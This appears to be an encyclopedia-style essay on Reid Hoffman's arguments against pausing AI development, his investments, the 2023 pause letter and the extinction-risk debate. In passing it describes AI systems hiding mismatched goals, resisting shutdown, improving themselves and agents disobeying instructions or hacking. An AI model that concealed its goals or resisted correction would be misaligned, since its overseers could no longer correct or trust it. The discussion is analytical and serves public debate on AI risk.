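# Reid Hoffman on AI existential risk and proposals to pause AI development

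## Hoffman's part in the AI industry and the claims he answers

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and was one of the first funders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has argued against proposals to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of those proposals are motivated by fear of existential risk, the risk that an event kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Hoffman thinks a halt would fail or do harm, and that people should keep developing the technology carefully. The dispute in its current form began with an open letter in March 2023 and was continuing in autumn 2026, when heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace.

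### Career and investments

Hoffman comes from Palo Alto, California, and was one of the entrepreneurs who built the payments company PayPal in the late 1990s. Fortune (2025) estimated his wealth at $2.6 billion. He has been at the venture capital firm Greylock since 2009. According to Greylock's *Reid Hoffman* (2020), he looks for young companies whose products could reach hundreds of millions of people.

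Hoffman has been involved in AI since at least December 2015, when OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company. He was one of its donors, alongside Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others, who together committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) warned that human-level AI could do society damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly". The founders saw this risk as a reason to have a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

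By 2018, OpenAI's funding was in doubt. Musk wanted control of OpenAI, Altman refused, and Musk left. The journalist Rivlin (2025) reports in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”* that Hoffman then committed another $10 million and joined the board. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year, Hoffman led its first commercial funding round, although the company had no business plan or product plan. OpenAI capped these first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI (2019) named Hoffman's charitable foundation as the investor, which matters for any estimate of what he personally stood to gain.

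In early 2022 Hoffman co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI, with Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The company trained its own large language models and made a chatbot called Pi. In June 2023 it announced that it had raised $1.3 billion in a round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia (Inflection AI, 2023). The round valued the company at $4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia*.

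Hoffman had also sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, so he was now a director of one company and a founder of another that made a rival AI assistant. In *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, Meyer (2023) asked specialists in corporate governance about these two roles. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors thought recusal from particular votes could not resolve the conflict, because AI affects every part of a company's strategy. Meyer reported that the arrangement was legal.

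In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees, and agreed to pay the startup $650 million, largely to license its software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Inflection told its investors, including Greylock, that they would get back more than they had invested, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported. Hoffman recused himself from the Microsoft board's discussions, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*.

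In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, a podcast recorded on 17 June 2026, Hoffman said he would not stand for re-election to Microsoft's board and would serve until the end of the year. He wanted the time for Manas AI, a company he co-founded that uses AI to propose small molecules as candidate drugs.

Hoffman has set out his views on AI in two books. *Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI* (2023) credits OpenAI's model GPT-4 as co-author. He told Fortune (2023) that he had access to the model from July or August 2022, more than six months before the public did. He presents AI in the book as "amplification intelligence", a tool that extends what people can do. *Superagency* (January 2025), written with the technology writer Greg Beato, is more of a polemic. It defends "permissionless innovation", the practice of letting developers release products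 without prior approval, against people who want official oversight first. The book's reviewer in Kirkus Reviews called these ideas "industry-friendly" and found its comparisons too simple, such as one between rules for language models and laws against robbery.

### Two accounts of his exit from OpenAI's board

On 3 March 2023, less than three weeks before the date on the pause letter, Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board, citing a conflict of interest. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Greylock was funding companies, such as the presentation maker Tome, that paid for OpenAI's tools. In his post, which NECN quoted, Hoffman wondered whether his seat might appear to give some companies an economic advantage. He wrote that OpenAI had avoided conflicts so far and that by leaving he could prevent later ones.

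That November, days after the board fired Altman, Semafor published a different account. *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it. It also reported that Hoffman played down his role at Inflection, telling people he had helped create it largely for Suleyman's sake. Semafor relied on unnamed people familiar with the situation. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond.

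Both versions of Hoffman's exit involve a conflict of interest, and his own post mentioned Inflection as well as Greylock's portfolio. They differ mainly on whose decision it was, where one relies on a public statement from an interested party and the other on anonymous testimony. Neither version involves a quarrel over safety, so his exit is poor evidence of what he thought about the dangers of OpenAI's work.

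### The argument that AI could end humanity

Hoffman has spent the most effort answering the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains parts of the argument in a few sentences and cites longer treatments by Joseph Carlsmith and Richard Ngo.

The argument that AI poses an existential risk begins with AI companies' goal of building systems that match or surpass people at almost every intellectual task. Its supporters see no natural barrier that would stop the companies from succeeding.

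Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing out its aims line by line. A system trained this way can learn to pursue a goal that matches the developers' wishes during training but departs from them later. OpenAI listed this problem among its concerns in 2019, describing it as "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator".

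A mismatch of goals does limited damage as long as somebody can notice it and retrain the system or switch it off. So the argument also depends on the claim that people may be unable to correct a system more capable than they are. Such a system could hide the mismatch. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach its goal, whatever that is, while it is off. If it took over resources that people need to live, they could die as a side effect.

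Competition makes these problems more pressing, because a company that stops to solve them risks losing its lead to one that does not. Each company therefore has a reason to train its next model before anyone knows how to control it. OpenAI shared this worry and said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race in which safety would be hard to put first.

The argument requires superhuman capability, mismatched goals and failed correction, so doubts about them compound. For example, someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the ones before it, puts the chance of all three at one in eight. Competition affects these odds by leaving less time for research, which makes a mismatch that nobody can correct more likely. A pause would act directly on competition, but a person can accept the whole argument and still oppose a pause if they think the time gained would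 be short or badly used.

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* described a camp of critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, who think the letter exaggerates the power of language models and draws attention away from present harms such as biased recommendations and misinformation. Hoffman cannot easily make the first objection, because he defends the valuations of AI companies by arguing that AI may supply intelligence across the whole economy at the scale and price of electricity. If he is right about that, his disagreement with the letter has to concern what follows from AI's power.

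Two distinctions recur in his writing. One is between misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, and loss of control, which is harm done by AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives a clear example of potential misuse, in which researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could design biochemical weapons. The argument for extinction sketched above is about loss of control, which even a careful company with good intentions could cause. The two problems need different remedies, because keeping criminals away from a model does not help its makers control it.

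The argument is also distinct from the people who make it, many of whom belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk from AI. One can find the argument sound without joining the movement, and many of the letter's signatories were from outside it.

### What the pause letter asked for

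The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

The central demand of the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was that "all AI labs" immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

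The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules for the design of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance. The rules were to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

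The requested pause would not have affected most AI research or any product already on the market. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute stressed that the pause concerned the very small number of companies able to train what people now call frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

The letter was also vague on important points. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, which researchers treat as a fair proxy for power, but it named no figure. The letter also did not say what should happen if the safety rules were not ready after six months. It called for a pause of at least six months, but another passage said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.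 Read strictly, that standard could keep a pause in force for years. The institute conceded that the government measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them.

### What his financial interests show

Hoffman opposes a halt to AI development while holding many stakes in the AI industry, which invites the objection that he has a financial interest in his position. In October 2025 he disclosed that Greylock had invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). By June 2026 he was an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had each filed to go public, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*), who remarked on his "vested interest" in the opinions he was giving about the market. Neither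 report gives the size of the holdings.

In 2023 the interest was more immediate. Inflection announced its $1.3 billion in funding within the six months the letter had proposed for a pause, and it was assembling 22,000 Nvidia chips to train and run a new generation of large models. The letter would have stopped Inflection only from going beyond GPT-4, and Maginative described a massive gap between Inflection's technology and OpenAI's. Still, a company raising money to catch up with the leaders was unlikely to welcome a limit at the leaders' current level.

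Hoffman's financial interests are a good reason to check his arguments carefully and look for what they leave out, since people with money at stake tend to notice the considerations that favour them, often sincerely. Those interests do not refute his arguments, because if a pause would fail for the reasons he gives, it would fail regardless of who owned the shares. His investments may also have followed from his convictions, since in 2015 he gave to a non-profit that offered donors no return.

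Readers have the most reason to discount Hoffman's claims when his word is the evidence. When David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it, Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys". A reader can do little with that praise except note that his firm had invested in Anthropic. An argument about whether governments could enforce a moratorium needs less discounting, because readers can examine its premises.

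Supporters of a pause have faced the same objection. Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, X.AI. Commenting on Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred quoted a Forbes article that attributed the call for a pause to Musk's wish to slow down competitors who had got ahead of him. Aldred gave that explanation a weight of perhaps 20 percent, but he had signed the letter anyway because he thought it would do more good than harm.

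## His view of extinction risk, effective altruism and "doomers"

Hoffman usually explains how he weighs the risk of extinction with comparisons, not numbers. Cars are his favourite.

### The drive to the airport

In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, Liedtke (2025) asked Hoffman about the fears of AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has come to think that AI could endanger humanity. Hoffman said he compares many risks with the drive to the airport, which is more dangerous than the flight. He does not worry much about a risk at "the automobile-level of percentage". If someone tells him the risk is much bigger and could be existential, he takes that as a reason to put more effort into steering.

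A percentage doesn't show how many people would share the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that one drive to the airport carries a one in five million chance of death. If all eight billion people took such a drive, about 1,600 would die, and the rest would carry on and perhaps build safer roads. A single event with the same chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but if it happened, nobody would survive to learn from it and nobody would be born afterwards. The driver also chose the trip, while most people have no say in whether companies build advanced AI.

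"Automobile-level" is ambiguous too. It could mean the risk of dying on one drive or over a lifetime on the roads. For an American, the lifetime risk is roughly 1 in 100, or 50,000 times the figure above. Most people accept that risk in return for decades of useful journeys. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies at once means 80 million expected deaths, and few people would accept it just because it matched their lifetime risk on the roads.

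The second half of Hoffman's answer shows that he sees a difference between the two kinds of risk, but he did not say how large an existential risk would have to be before steering was not enough. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, came close to asking him in *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), when he said that some people might accept a 10 percent chance that humanity drives itself off a cliff, while others would never board a plane with those odds. Hoffman replied that somebody will build the technology whatever the odds, so the developers who care about safety should lead. He did not say what odds he would accept.

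He also told Greenberg that physicists had warned President Truman of a 1 percent chance that the atomic bomb would melt the Earth's crust. That history is wrong. Manhattan Project physicists had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations had all but ruled it out before the first test. The true history better supports Hoffman's critics, because those physicists had a theory good enough to estimate the danger in advance, and nobody has such a theory for AI.

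He has since narrowed the range a little. In Center for Humane Technology's *Possible with Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger*, recorded after a second open letter had called for a pause, the technology critic Aza Raskin described a race to build systems that nobody can control. Hoffman put the probability of that future "above zero". He rejected a 60 percent chance of extinction, a figure he attributed to Hinton, and said he would believe such odds only for something like a massive asteroid on a collision course. Hinton has more often said 10 to 20 percent in public. Hoffman's answers are consistent with a probability of 10 percent or of 0.01 percent, which would call for very different policies.

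### Why he thinks the odds are low

One of his reasons is that nobody can see far enough ahead. He told Greenberg that people are storytelling creatures, and that a compelling story about a volcano god does not make the god real. Current methods might reach a limit, or they might produce only "savants", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, as he thought GPT-4 was. Or a system might grow up among people and come to see itself as one of them.

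These are fair reasons to distrust anyone who is certain of doom. They are weaker reasons for thinking the risk is small, since bad outcomes are as hard to foresee as good ones. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Hoffman pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 did not write better code than strong programmers, and models have improved enormously since then. His statements about capability are also hard to reconcile. In late January 2025 he told Liedtke that "some version of superintelligence" already existed. Three days after that interview appeared, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he said it was not at all clear that anyone would get to a superintelligence. He may have meant systems that beat people at some things in the first case and, in the second, systems that beat people at everything, which are the only kind that matter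 to the argument that AI could cause extinction.

He also believes that larger models are easier to align with what people want. He considered the evidence somewhat stronger than a hypothesis and somewhat weaker than a proof. If the trend holds, AI will be safer in the future than it is now.

Greenberg objected that failures become more dangerous as models improve, even if they become rarer. A weak model that misbehaves might give out a napalm recipe that anyone could find online. A stronger one could help a bomb-maker fix mistakes, and a still stronger one could order the ingredients and hide what they were for. If failures become half as likely but ten times as damaging, the expected damage is five times as large. Hoffman called this a great point, then said that his main worry was AI in the hands of bad actors and that other concerns were to some degree "people beating drums to be heard".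 He addressed the danger from people like Greenberg's bomb-maker, but not the danger of a powerful system failing with no criminal involved.

### AI among other existential risks

Hoffman also argues that AI lowers the total risk to humanity, even though it adds some. *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, a third party's condensed notes on one of his video interviews, is the source for this argument. Humanity already faces pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. AI adds some chance of a superintelligent machine out of control, but it could also help people stop pandemics or deflect an asteroid. People can already make biological weapons without AI. AI might make this easier, but Hoffman sees no other real defence against such weapons. He concludes that AI improves humanity's chances a lot, even without perfect control.

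This is the right way to set up the problem, and invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose that without advanced AI the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 3 percent. Suppose AI cuts that to 2 percent but brings a separate risk of its own, *a*. If the two are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.5 percent, the total risk is about 2.5 percent and Hoffman is right. With *a* at 5 percent, it is 6.9 percent, more than double the risk without AI. The break-even point is just over 1 percent. Even an AI that eliminated every other danger would remove only the original 3 percent, so humanity would still be worse off if *a* were higher than that. The argument therefore depends on the size of *a*, which Hoffman does not give.

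Hoffman also compares AI with no AI at all, while many of his opponents want AI later. In the example, AI removes one percentage point of risk over a century, or about 0.01 points a year. A five-year delay would therefore add about 0.05 points of risk, and would be worth it if the extra time cut AI's own risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Hoffman could reply that today's models already help attackers, so going without better defences would be unusually dangerous in the next few years. That is plausible for biological weapons, and it would mean that delay adds more risk than this estimate.

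### Bad actors, autonomy and self-improving code

When Hoffman names specific dangers, he usually starts with people who misuse AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations he listed rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the power grid. This is why he is wary of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even though he sat for eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards and then ask it how to make anthrax. A company that runs its model as a service can keep logs and notice such requests.

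The list has varied with the occasion. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023) reported that in December 2023 he was worried about Russian interference in the coming US election. At the Council he said that the transition worried him most, because people handle new technologies badly, and he blamed the arrival of the printing press for nearly a century of religious war.

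He has taken loss of control more seriously than his remark about drums suggests. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked about bots that earn money and belong to nobody. Hoffman said autonomy and self-improving code were lines to cross carefully, and he expected early regulation to require a responsible owner for every AI system. If he heard that someone had released an unmonitored, self-evolving bot, he would advise people to "capture it or kill it today". He said he was thinking of cyberattacks and leaving existential risk aside. A month later he told Greenberg that AI groups should go into radical self-improvement very carefully, "if at all, maybe never".

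By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents had an identifiable owner with a safety staff, so the rule Hoffman expected in 2023 would not have been enough to prevent their misbehavior.

Hoffman does not think that incidents of AI agents disobeying instructions point towards extinction. CEOInterviews.AI, a site that compiles interviews with executives and investors, quotes him as saying that "not following directions doesn't lead to existential risk". He was discussing an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and was struck that the AI could hack as well as a capable human. He is right that an agent that disobeys, gets caught and gets shut down has not endangered humanity. But the argument for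 extinction depends on AIs having goals that differ from ours and on people failing to correct them, and disobedient agents are evidence about both. The published cases also include only those that somebody noticed.

Another quotation on the same site suggests that his position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has changed. In 2023 he thought developers should perhaps never pursue it. He now talks as though they already are, though he still wants them to be careful. He compares steering AI through this stage to driving round a bend, and says it means making alignment "a little better" and having AIs study the self-improving ones.

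He told Raskin that improving control is worthwhile but 100 percent control is a "chimera", because programmers have struggled even to prove that ordinary software does what it should. His opponents could agree and still conclude that nobody should build a system whose failure would be fatal.

### The statement of September 2026

Hoffman (2026) wrote in *AI for All Americans*, a 16 September essay, that "there is genuine existential risk" and called it "genuinely complicated". He noted that researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared their employers were mismanaging the risk of extinction. He wrote that many experts were wrestling with the problem in good faith.

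He had already conceded to Raskin that the risk was above zero, so the change is mostly in tone. In 2023 he described many of the people raising alarms as beating drums, though he allowed that they might mean well. In 2026 he treated their subject as a serious policy problem and applauded proposals by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development and independent evaluators.

His interviews from about the same time are more dismissive. According to the AI-assisted summary on CEOInterviews.AI, he called existential risk "way overblown". In an episode of his own podcast about Anthropic's call for a slower pace, he and his co-host discussed Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction from AI is above 10 percent. Hoffman named biological threats, cyberattacks and lost jobs as the real risks. The most natural reading of his view is that extinction risk is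 genuine but much smaller than people like Hubinger believe, which makes the lack of a number from Hoffman matter more.

### Effective altruism and the OpenAI crisis

Effective altruists funded research into the long-term dangers of AI well before ChatGPT, and the movement became part of a public fight in November 2023. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, two of the three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. Within days more than 95 percent of the staff had threatened to quit, and Altman soon returned.

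The evidence was mixed on whether fear of AI led the board to dismiss Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told staff that the dismissal had been necessary to make sure the company's AI benefited everyone. Emmett Shear, whom the board installed as interim chief executive, said it had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

Newsio's *Ex-OpenAI director Reid Hoffman says we still don’t ‘fully know’* (2023) reported that Hoffman, speaking at a WIRED event in San Francisco on 5 December, said his reaction to the board's announcement of Altman's removal from OpenAI had been "What's going on?" and that he still did not think the reasons were fully known. But he said the world was in "a much better place" with Altman back in charge, according to IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure*. He had been in touch with Altman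 since leaving the board that March but had not spoken to any board members.

There is no known first-hand statement by Hoffman that mentions effective altruism by name. In *Techno-Optimism vs. Techno-Pessimism* (Wright, 2024), he and Wright discuss the OpenAI affair for about fourteen minutes, as well as the kind of AI pessimism that irks Hoffman most, but none of the recording's chapter titles mentions the movement. His disagreement with effective altruists who fear AI may have little to do with their method. Adding up every existential risk and asking whether a new technology lowers the total, as he does, is the kind of accounting they do, though they would want to see the figures.

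### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman's name for his own position has changed. In May 2023 he told Cowen that he was "an advocate for acceleration" and that moving fast was part of becoming safer. By January 2025, when *Superagency* came out, he was a "bloomer", one of four labels that he explained at the Council on Foreign Relations:

- **Doomers** expect the robots to come for us and want to do everything possible to stop AI.
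- **Gloomers** think AI is inevitable but will turn out badly, with heavy job losses.
- **Zoomers** want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible.
- **Bloomers** want to speed towards the benefits while being smart about the risks.

In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, Hoffman said that being a bloomer doesn't mean slowing to a crawl, because countries and industries still have to stay ahead of their competitors. At the Council, he said that any suffering before cheap AI medical assistants arrive is "all on us" for not building them sooner.

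Hoffman says "doomer" is not an insult because doomers use the word themselves. Some do, but his definition fits few of the people he argues with. The pause letter's proposal, for instance, would not have affected most AI research. The labels also combine how optimistic someone is about AI with the policy they favor, so they don't fit someone who expects AI to be wonderful eventually, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone, and wants to wait until that chance falls.

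Asked to make the doomers' case as if in a school debate, Hoffman said that machines much smarter than people might serve hostile humans, or might decide they had no use for "semi-stupid monkeys" who were in the way. He also mentioned how fast machines think. He left out the step that worries researchers most, in which ordinary training produces a goal that nobody intended or can correct. Without that step, the machines seem to need a motive for turning on people, which makes the case sound more like the *Terminator* films than it should.

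None of the four labels involves an estimate of the risk. In a favourable review that Asia Times republished in 2025, Urban Lehner found *Superagency* well informed but wrote that Hoffman and Beato never say how serious the risk of a Terminator scenario is, or how best to address it if it is not negligible.

Hoffman and Beato's best reply to those who ask for the size of the risk in advance is that people can learn how dangerous a technology is only by using it. They want companies to release AI gradually to many kinds of users, so that developers can find and fix flaws. They also argue that innovation is a form of regulation. Early motorists broke wrists and jaws cranking their engines until Charles Kettering invented the electric starter in 1911. Cadillac had it on sale a year later because safety and comfort sold cars.

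That works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage. A manufacturer can learn from a broken wrist what to fix. It works less well if a system behaves properly until it is powerful enough to do serious harm, because earlier releases would look reassuring and the first clear failure might leave no chance to correct it. Lehner accepted the point about innovation but doubted that innovation alone could contain such a risk.

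In his September 2026 account of the debate, Hoffman wrote about "extreme accelerationists", who want AI developed at full speed, and "extreme decelerationists", who want it stopped altogether, instead of using the four labels. He disagreed with both groups. He placed the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI between them, among people who fear extinction and want the most powerful models to advance more slowly.

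## His case against pausing AI development

By early May 2023, less than seven weeks after the date on the pause letter, Hoffman had given his view of it to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. He said on *Conversations with Tyler* that he had told them the "slow down" narrative was "actually dangerous" and advised them to ask which dangers people need protection from, starting with bad actors. He was blunter in September at the CogX Festival in London, where he called a halt "foolish" and "anti-humanist" and said that development should, if anything, go faster (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*).

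He has given four main arguments since then, and some could be right even if others are wrong. For example, someone could agree with him that a letter won't stop everyone and still think the benefits of a delay would outweigh the drawbacks.

### Who would obey a pause

At CogX, Hoffman mocked the idea that "every human being is going to stop" because of a letter. He made the argument more fully in a podcast conversation with Raskin, which the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast as *FEED DROP*. He said pause letters are "frankly dumb" because only conscientious developers heed them, while the others carry on, leaving the technology to the people who care least about the letters' concerns.

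Hoffman was right about voluntary compliance, since no leading laboratory stopped after the 2023 letter. His argument also counts against a unilateral pause, at least by a company that isn't far ahead. But the letter called for governments to step in if the laboratories did not act, and a law, if enforced, can bind people who don't share its purpose. To defeat the whole proposal, he would also need to show that governments could not or would not enforce a halt. He told Raskin that China was only part of the problem because some groups in the US technology industry would also keep racing, but those are the groups an American law could reach most easily.

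Raskin would not call himself simply for or against a pause. He blamed the race, in which companies chase trillions of dollars under "the maximum incentives to cut corners on safety" and anyone who declines a profitable shortcut loses to someone who takes it. He wanted developers to coordinate so that people still get the benefits. Earlier in the conversation he had described how a rule might do this for social media. He said Amazon lost 1 percent of revenue for every 100 milliseconds of extra loading time. He argued that if a democratic body slowed the most harmful networks by a few hundred milliseconds, their owners would soon fix the harm, and the companies would still compete but toward a better goal.

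Hoffman assumes the AI race will continue. He wants critics to propose measures that would "change the probability landscape" while many groups compete, and he thinks a committee of 3,000 stakeholders is a good way to kill a project. Yet he "completely" agreed when Raskin called for institutions that help altruistic groups outcompete selfish ones. He and Raskin seem to differ mostly on whether anyone can change the rules of the race in time, which Hoffman's point about who obeys a pause letter doesn't settle.

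### What six months would cost

Hoffman also thinks delay harms people. He told Raskin that companies could put an AI medical assistant on every phone within a few months, which might give five billion people medical advice.

A rough calculation shows how much safety a pause would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent one death in ten, and that a six-month pause postpones this by six months. The pause then costs 3 million lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the pause breaks even when it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by

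3 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0375 percentage points,

or about 1 in 2,700. Even if AI were going to prevent every death from the day it arrived, the threshold would be only 0.375 points. It would be higher if the sum included the wealth and relief from illness that people would have to wait for, and lower if it included future generations.

Whether a pause could meet that threshold depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1 percent, a six-month pause would have to remove about a twenty-seventh of it. If the risk is 0.01 percent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay.

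Hoffman's worry about who would obey a pause also matters here. Suppose a pause lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points if everyone stops but raises it by 0.1 percentage points if only the careful developers do. If the pause causes 3 million deaths in either case, it is worth trying only when the chance that everyone stops is above 69 percent.

His own example suggests that a pause would do less harm than this. He said the medical assistant depended on getting liability law right and on paying for fairly cheap computation. Neither requires a more powerful model, and companies could keep deploying their existing models during a halt to training new frontier models. The harm would be greater in medical research, where some cures may depend on models that nobody has trained yet.

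### Cars and seat belts

Hoffman's third argument is that people make a technology safe by building and using it. He said at CogX that the first car makers knew little about seat belts or crumple zones, and that if everyone had waited for these features, his audience would have arrived by horse and carriage. Fortune (2023) reported that he made the same comparison at a conference that December, saying society would have no cars if it had considered only the crashes and not the benefits.

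This is a fair account of how engineers learn, but it depends on society surviving each crash. A car crash killed a few people, and everyone else could go on to build a better car. The seat belt is also an awkward example for an opponent of regulation, because it took a law to put one in every car. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but American federal rules required belts in new cars only from 1968, and many people died in the meantime because they had no belt.

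Hoffman also said at CogX that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer. But as Greenberg objected, failures can become rarer and still do more total damage.

### Slowing down and seeing ahead

At Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference on 7 December 2026, Hoffman gave a different reason for not slowing down. He said people often hope that slowing down now will let them predict the future perfectly, but it won't. "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). Asked about 2029, he said it would be chaotic.

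Slower progress might help with prediction a little, because evaluators would have longer to measure each model before the next one arrived. But supporters of a pause care more about safety work than prediction. The pause letter asked for time to write safety rules and set up audits, which can make a system safer even if nobody knows what 2029 will look like.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the people who build and govern AI can change the odds, so it is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Hoffman made a similar assumption when he asked Raskin's side for measures that would shift the probabilities. On that assumption, he should judge a pause by what developers would do with the extra months.

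### AI for cyber defence

Hoffman's favourite example of how faster AI development can improve safety is computer security. In 2023 he told Cowen that a phone could warn its owner when a call from a child asking for money might be a scam. By December 2026 he was predicting a "cyber hurricane" for the following year and putting the chance that people would have to rewrite the internet "above 0%". Encryption built into chips would be the slowest part to fix. He pointed to attacks in October that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France, and thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. Hoffman wanted computing power and effort to go into defence rather than a halt to AI development in this field.

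But Hoffman had published an essay in July called *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here*, whose subtitle warned that AI helps attackers before defenders and that the dangerous years in between had begun. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will benefit in the short term and defenders later. If so, each jump in capability gives attackers a new head start, which is a reason to make the jumps smaller or to give defenders new models first. Faster progress helps only if defenders catch up sooner, which depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations repair their systems.

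Hoffman is right that defenders cannot wait, because a pause at the frontier would not take open-weight models away from attackers who already have them. The break-in at Hugging Face also supports him, because safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered the defenders. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the company when it tried to use them to analyse the intrusion, and it had to use Chinese open-weight models instead. Giving trusted defenders wider access would solve that problem whatever the pace of frontier training.

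### The rules he would accept

Hoffman supports some regulation. In 2023 he proposed to Cowen that developers be required to show that their models pass extensive safety tests, such as refusing to help build a bomb. A developer would be liable if its model did harm of a kind the tests covered, and the user would be responsible for other harm. He also wanted developers to be liable where they are much better placed than their customers to prevent harm, and a person to be accountable for every AI agent. He wanted the Commerce Department to have the leading role.

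This would give companies a clear standard and a reason to meet it. But developers would answer only for dangers that someone had thought to test for, and loss of control may come from a danger that no one had thought of testing. Companies would also have an interest in keeping the tests narrow. Raskin raised a similar problem when he and Hoffman discussed a law requiring companies to answer questions about their products' effects. Hoffman said he agreed "1000%" with the need for transparency and suggested that companies might answer to the government first. Raskin added that companies should not get to frame the questions.

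By January 2025 Hoffman was putting more weight on the market. When Fortune (2025) raised the idea that society as a whole should decide what gets built, he replied that he had never seen that happen. He said that people have a right to build and offer a product, that others have a right to adopt it, and that "broadly, the market can choose". He allowed that cigarettes and opioids were harder cases. The same preference appears throughout *Superagency*, which defends permissionless innovation. Customers can weigh the harm a product might do to them, but they have much less reason to weigh harm to people who didn't buy it, and extinction would be the extreme case of such harm.

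### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The debate changed on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He agreed with Hoffman that a pause had made little sense in 2023, but his reason was that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

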